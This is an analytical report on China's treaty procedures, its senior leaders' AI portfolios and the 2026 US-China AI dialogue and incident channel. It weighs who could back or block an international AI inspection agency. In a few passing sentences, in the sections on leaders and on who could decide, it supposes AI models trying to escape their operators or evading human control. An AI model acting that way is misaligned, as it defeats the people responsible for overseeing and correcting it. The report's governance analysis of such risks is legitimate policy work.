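| Carrying it out | Ministries issue orders; the legislature amends laws | The Central Military Commission instructs the PLA (inferred) |

Lesser obligations need fewer approvals. The law also allows agreements in the name of the government or of a single department, and many of these never go to the legislature. If the CAC and an American agency made an agreement to exchange incident reports, and it did not contradict Chinese law, the State Council might be the highest state body involved. A political commitment requires no treaty procedure. A foreign government that wants an early result therefore has a procedural reason to start with notification.

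Ratification in China can be quick or extremely slow. The WAICO agreement took less than four months. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, days before the convention took effect. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, in 1996 and has never ratified it. The United States has not ratified the test ban either, which gives Beijing an easy reason to wait. An AI treaty could also go unratified in China if the United States signed it but the Senate did not act on it.

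Article 19 of the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires China to follow a comparable procedure when it amends or leaves a treaty it has ratified, so a ministry that disliked an agency could not withdraw China from it on its own. Article 15 requires the Standing Committee to publish in its gazette the treaties it ratifies. The full WAICO agreement should therefore appear there, although the article sets no deadline. Publication would settle much of the uncertainty about WAICO's powers.

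### Where the party decides

Under the 2022 measures, officials must report a treaty to the party's Central Committee before China concludes it if the treaty affects vital national interests in politics, diplomacy, the economy, society or security. An agency with inspectors would affect most of these areas. The Central Committee has about 200 members and usually meets only once a year. Between meetings the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise its powers, so in practice such a report would go to Xi and a few colleagues. The measures do not describe how these leaders decide or whom they consult.

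The legislature is unlikely to reject an AI treaty that Xi has approved. The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026) puts the whole legislative process under the party's leadership, especially the "centralised and unified" leadership of the Central Committee. The plan covers laws, not treaties, but the same people vote on both.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can attach reservations to a treaty if the treaty allows them, and China has often refused to let the International Court of Justice settle treaty disputes. If China made such a reservation and an AI agency later accused it of wrongly turning away an inspector, other members could raise the matter politically but could not take China to the court under that treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by banning reservations, but Beijing might then decline to join.

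### Five leaders and the bodies they lead

Ministries that disagree about an agency would take their views to different senior leaders. The table lists the posts that matter most for AI. The entries for Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang are as of mid-2026, and news reports from the autumn confirm the others' main posts.

| Leader | Main posts relevant to AI | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Party leader; state president; chair of the Central Military Commission and of the party's foreign affairs, economic and national security commissions | No longer chairs the cyberspace commission |
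| Cai Qi | Politburo Standing Committee; head of the party's General Office; chair of the cyberspace commission | Took over that commission from Xi |
| Ding Xuexiang | Politburo Standing Committee; executive vice premier; chair of the science commission | The party revived this commission in 2023 |
| He Lifeng | Politburo; vice premier; head of the economic commission's office | Formerly ran the NDRC |
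| Wang Yi | Politburo; foreign minister; head of the foreign affairs commission's office | Returned as foreign minister in 2023 |

Xi is the only one of the five with authority over both the PLA and the civilian government. He could order a general and an NDRC official to accept the same inspection clause, but Wang could not order either of them to.

Cai is Xi's chief of staff, and Asia Society thinks he could become a key figure in talks with Washington. Zhuang Rongwen, who runs the CAC, also directs the cyberspace commission's office and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. If the CAC found that a Chinese model was trying to escape its operators, the warning could reach Cai quickly. But this channel was built mainly to control information, and officials who spend most of their time on political content may not take a technical warning seriously enough.

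Ding would hear about the same danger from the science ministry. Ding also has formal responsibility for the NDRC, whose current head, Zheng Shanjie, is a protégé of He Lifeng. Sheehan says this links the commission to Ding, He Lifeng and Premier Li Qiang, but he does not know how it affects the commission's influence. These ties might help the NDRC get its views heard, or they might leave it answering to leaders with different priorities.

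He Lifeng negotiates with Washington over tariffs and export controls, so he could tell Xi what China might get in return for accepting oversight. Wang Yi could explain how other governments would react to a refusal. These are inferences from their jobs, because neither man has published a case for or against an inspection agency.

The party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, when Cai, He and Wang will all be over 70. Xi has broken the party's informal retirement rules before, so they may stay. If they leave, a treaty that takes several years to negotiate will need their successors' support.

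### What the leaders have said about AI safety

The leadership's main statements support controls on AI but leave room for very different policies. The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 called for policies to develop AI as a strategic industry. In a passage on culture and online opinion, it also called for better management of generative AI. It put the system for supervising AI safety in the section on national security, near biosafety and cybersecurity. The planners, the CAC and the security services could each find support for their own work in the decision.

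The placement of the safety clause is good evidence that the party sees risks from AI beyond offensive chatbots. It is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, because the decision did not specify the risks. The decision also treated supervision as a domestic task.

In April 2025 Xi presided over a Politburo study session on AI, where he called for risk warnings and emergency response but also strongly demanded self-reliance in chips and basic software. Either side in a debate about oversight could cite the session. A scientist could argue that a country expecting unprecedented risks should compare its warnings with those of other countries, and a planner could reply that foreign inspectors would learn where China's chip industry was weakest.

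Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai was more specific about frontier risk. Officials could accurately quote his call to forestall loss of control in support of common tests for models that evade human control. They could also accurately quote his objection to stretching the concept of national security to oppose an agency that tracked chips.

Xi's statements at the two later summits with Trump were shorter. In Washington in September, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen in November, he called for coordination against AI safety risks, Global Times (2026) reported. Because he has repeated the idea of human control, it is unlikely to be only a phrase for one audience. But he did not say in these published remarks who should check that humans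 were in control. An official in Beijing can therefore propose cooperation on AI safety at little political risk, but proposing foreign inspections would go further than Xi has in public.

### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that the lack of a suitable institution may hold up US-China cooperation before mistrust does. A government needs people who can test a model, judge the security risk, work out the economic effects, negotiate abroad and get a decision from top leaders. In both countries, different institutions do these jobs, which creates an "expertise-authority gap" between those who can evaluate models and those with the authority to decide.

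Suppose researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new Chinese model could help an amateur design a dangerous virus. They would understand the test results but could not order the company to withhold the model. The CAC could act against a public service, though its tests mostly concern content. The foreign ministry could notify another government, but it relies heavily on outside experts such as those at Tsinghua and could not assess the finding itself. Turning the result into an international warning would require these institutions to work together or a senior leader to step in.

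China's model testers also seem less closely connected to companies and the security services than their American counterparts. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. Asia Society sees no comparably close ties between CnAISDA and Chinese laboratories. It also finds no sign that Chinese technical institutes have arranged with the police or biosecurity experts to test models in secret. Such arrangements would probably be secret themselves, but their absence would be a serious weakness if a treaty required tests for biological weapons.

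CAISI has expertise but little authority. It cannot block a release, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing model evaluations. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt whether an agreement with CAISI would last.

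Some senior Chinese officials have technical backgrounds. Huang Ru, a microelectronics scientist, is a vice-chair of the NDRC and reportedly manages an AI body there. Wu Zhaohui was an AI scientist before he became a vice-minister at MOST. Both could probably follow a technical dispute better than most of their colleagues, though neither background amounts to experience in testing frontier models.

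The gap in expertise explains slow talks better than it explains a refusal to join an agency. Few of the politicians who approved nuclear treaties could have inspected a reactor, so they relied on advisers and created agencies to carry out inspections. Xi could do the same with AI, and Asia Society thinks the dialogue with Washington might push China to concentrate its model testing in a smaller, more powerful group of institutions. But a leadership without a trusted evaluator has little basis for judging whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify inspections, so it may put off the decision until an accident forces it to decide.

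### Who represented China abroad

The officials China sent to five AI meetings from 2023 to 2026 ranged from a ministry department to members of the Politburo.

| Meeting | Leading Chinese representative | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister at MOST | A scientific agenda and a late invitation |
| Geneva dialogue, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Bilateral talks with American diplomats and White House officials |
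| Paris summit, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | An early invitation to the top leadership and a wider economic agenda |
| WAICO signing, July 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | A treaty that China had proposed |
| New York trade consultations, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | His regular counterpart, Bessent, led the American side |

Published accounts differ on who represented China in Paris. Sheehan names Zhang, while Asia Society mentions a vice-minister from MOST. Zhang led the delegation, and the foreign ministry announced at the time that he was attending as Xi's special representative. A vice-minister could also have gone, since delegations usually include officials of several ranks, but calling the MOST official China's leading representative would understate the level at which China took part.

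China's commitment did not rise steadily with the rank of its delegates. Wang Yi far outranks a ministry department head, but the published aims of the treaty he signed require little of China. The Geneva officials were junior but dealt directly with American concerns about AI risk. A high-ranking delegate can make a decision easier to carry out at home, but their presence doesn't show how much China is prepared to give up.

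The full list of participants can be more useful than the leader's name. According to Sheehan, China's Geneva delegation also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. So by 2024 the government had brought most of the main civilian agencies and a party body into the discussion. The published list does not include the PLA or the MSS, which suggests the talks were not meant to settle military or intelligence questions. Officials from either could still have helped write the delegation's instructions.

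Asia Society will be watching for whether a future Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, the scientist who has supported a pause on frontier AI development. His presence would suggest that Beijing wanted a serious technical discussion, but it would not mean that China had accepted his views, since governments also bring experts to negotiations to answer the other side's arguments. The presence of an officer authorised by the Central Military Commission would be stronger evidence that China was willing to negotiate over military systems.

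### The US-China dialogue since May 2026

The current dialogue grew out of economic talks between the US and China. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, reportedly discussed it with Bessent before Xi and Trump met in Beijing in mid-May. Sheehan reports that both sides announced the dialogue after the summit, but Asia Society found that Beijing had listed it as a formal outcome while Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. Either way, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue before they had decided which institutions would run it.

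Bessent and He discussed AI in New York on 20 September, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended the trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out the Geneva round.

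Xi was in Washington that same week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the presidents met. Days earlier, He's team had discussed AI with the Americans, so it may have prepared the agreement, though the diplomats could have been negotiating too. Trump seemed to rule out anything more ambitious. Mint quotes him as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

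The White House published its account on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Apart from their different names for the technology, the main difference was that the White House promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised one "in November". This suggests that officials had agreed on most of the text. The channel is therefore much better documented than the later Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

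The Chinese government has not publicly named anyone to run the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Vice Premier He has led the talks but would hardly answer urgent technical messages himself. The national computer emergency response centre, under the CAC, would be a natural operator for cyber incidents. The foreign ministry might handle contact with Washington, and the MSS or the police might decide what information to release. This division of work is speculation. A workable channel would need one office with the authority to make the others respond.

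It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) says the White House was probably referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI there on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of experts, though officials may have met without announcing it.

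According to China's account of Shenzhen, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides pledged closer cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for a stable relationship. The following week Bessent described the military understanding. By the end of November, neither government had announced a list of reportable AI incidents, a joint test or a new legal agreement. VOA reported that Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Washington is therefore unlikely to propose an inspection agency while he is president.

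Keeping AI within the trade talks has advantages for both governments. He and Bessent meet regularly and have access to their leaders, which the Geneva officials lacked. They could also link safety duties to access to chips, which Chinese companies would welcome. But the arrangement exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The Straits Times expects more tension before the trade truce's January 2027 deadline. If He and Bessent stopped meeting, an incident channel might not continue unless it had its own staff.

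### Who could propose, delay, veto or approve

The table combines the published procedure with what each institution could probably do in practice. It assumes an agency with legal powers to inspect Chinese data centres.

| Actor | Propose | Delay | Veto | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and the top party leadership | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice |
| Foreign ministry | Yes, formally | Yes | No | No |
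| NDRC, MIIT, MOST and CAC | With the foreign ministry | Yes, during review | Only if the leaders defer to them | No |
| Police and MSS | Possible, but unlikely | Yes, on grounds of secrecy | Only if the leaders defer to them | No |
| PLA | Through the Central Military Commission | Yes | Only with Xi's backing | No |
| State Council | Yes | Yes | Formally | Formally, before signature |
| NPC Standing Committee | No | Yes | Formally | Formally, at ratification |
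| Scholars and companies | Informally | Through lobbying | No | No |

The foreign ministry is the most likely sponsor, because the procedure gives it that job and it could present an agency as part of Xi's support for global governance. Scholars could supply the design. For example, Xue Lan's proposal for recognising safety tests could become a foreign ministry paper if officials thought other governments would accept it. The NDRC or the CAC could also sponsor a proposal, but each would be inviting foreigners to examine work it controls.

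A ministry would need much less political strength to delay a decision than to veto it. The MSS could ask for a study of what inspectors might learn. The NDRC could propose waiting until China had more chips, and any ministry could suggest finishing the domestic AI law first. These requests would be reasonable, so outsiders would struggle to tell caution from obstruction. A deadline from Xi would make such requests harder to sustain. Without one, an unresolved objection could keep a draft from reaching the State Council for years.

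The security services and the PLA have the best chance of persuading Xi not to join. They could tell him that inspections would expose weaknesses in China's defences, and other ministries would lack the information to contradict them. Xi could still overrule the PLA, but he would then be responsible for the risk. A treaty that covered only commercial data centres would be easier for him to approve.

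Asia Society thinks the crucial question is who can explain frontier AI to Xi and influence his view of it. After a serious accident, he could receive several different accounts of what happened. The CAC might report a breach of its rules, the MSS a possible foreign attack, and the science ministry a model that its makers had failed to control. The science ministry's account would make the best case for an international agency, because a laboratory in another country could also lose control of a model.
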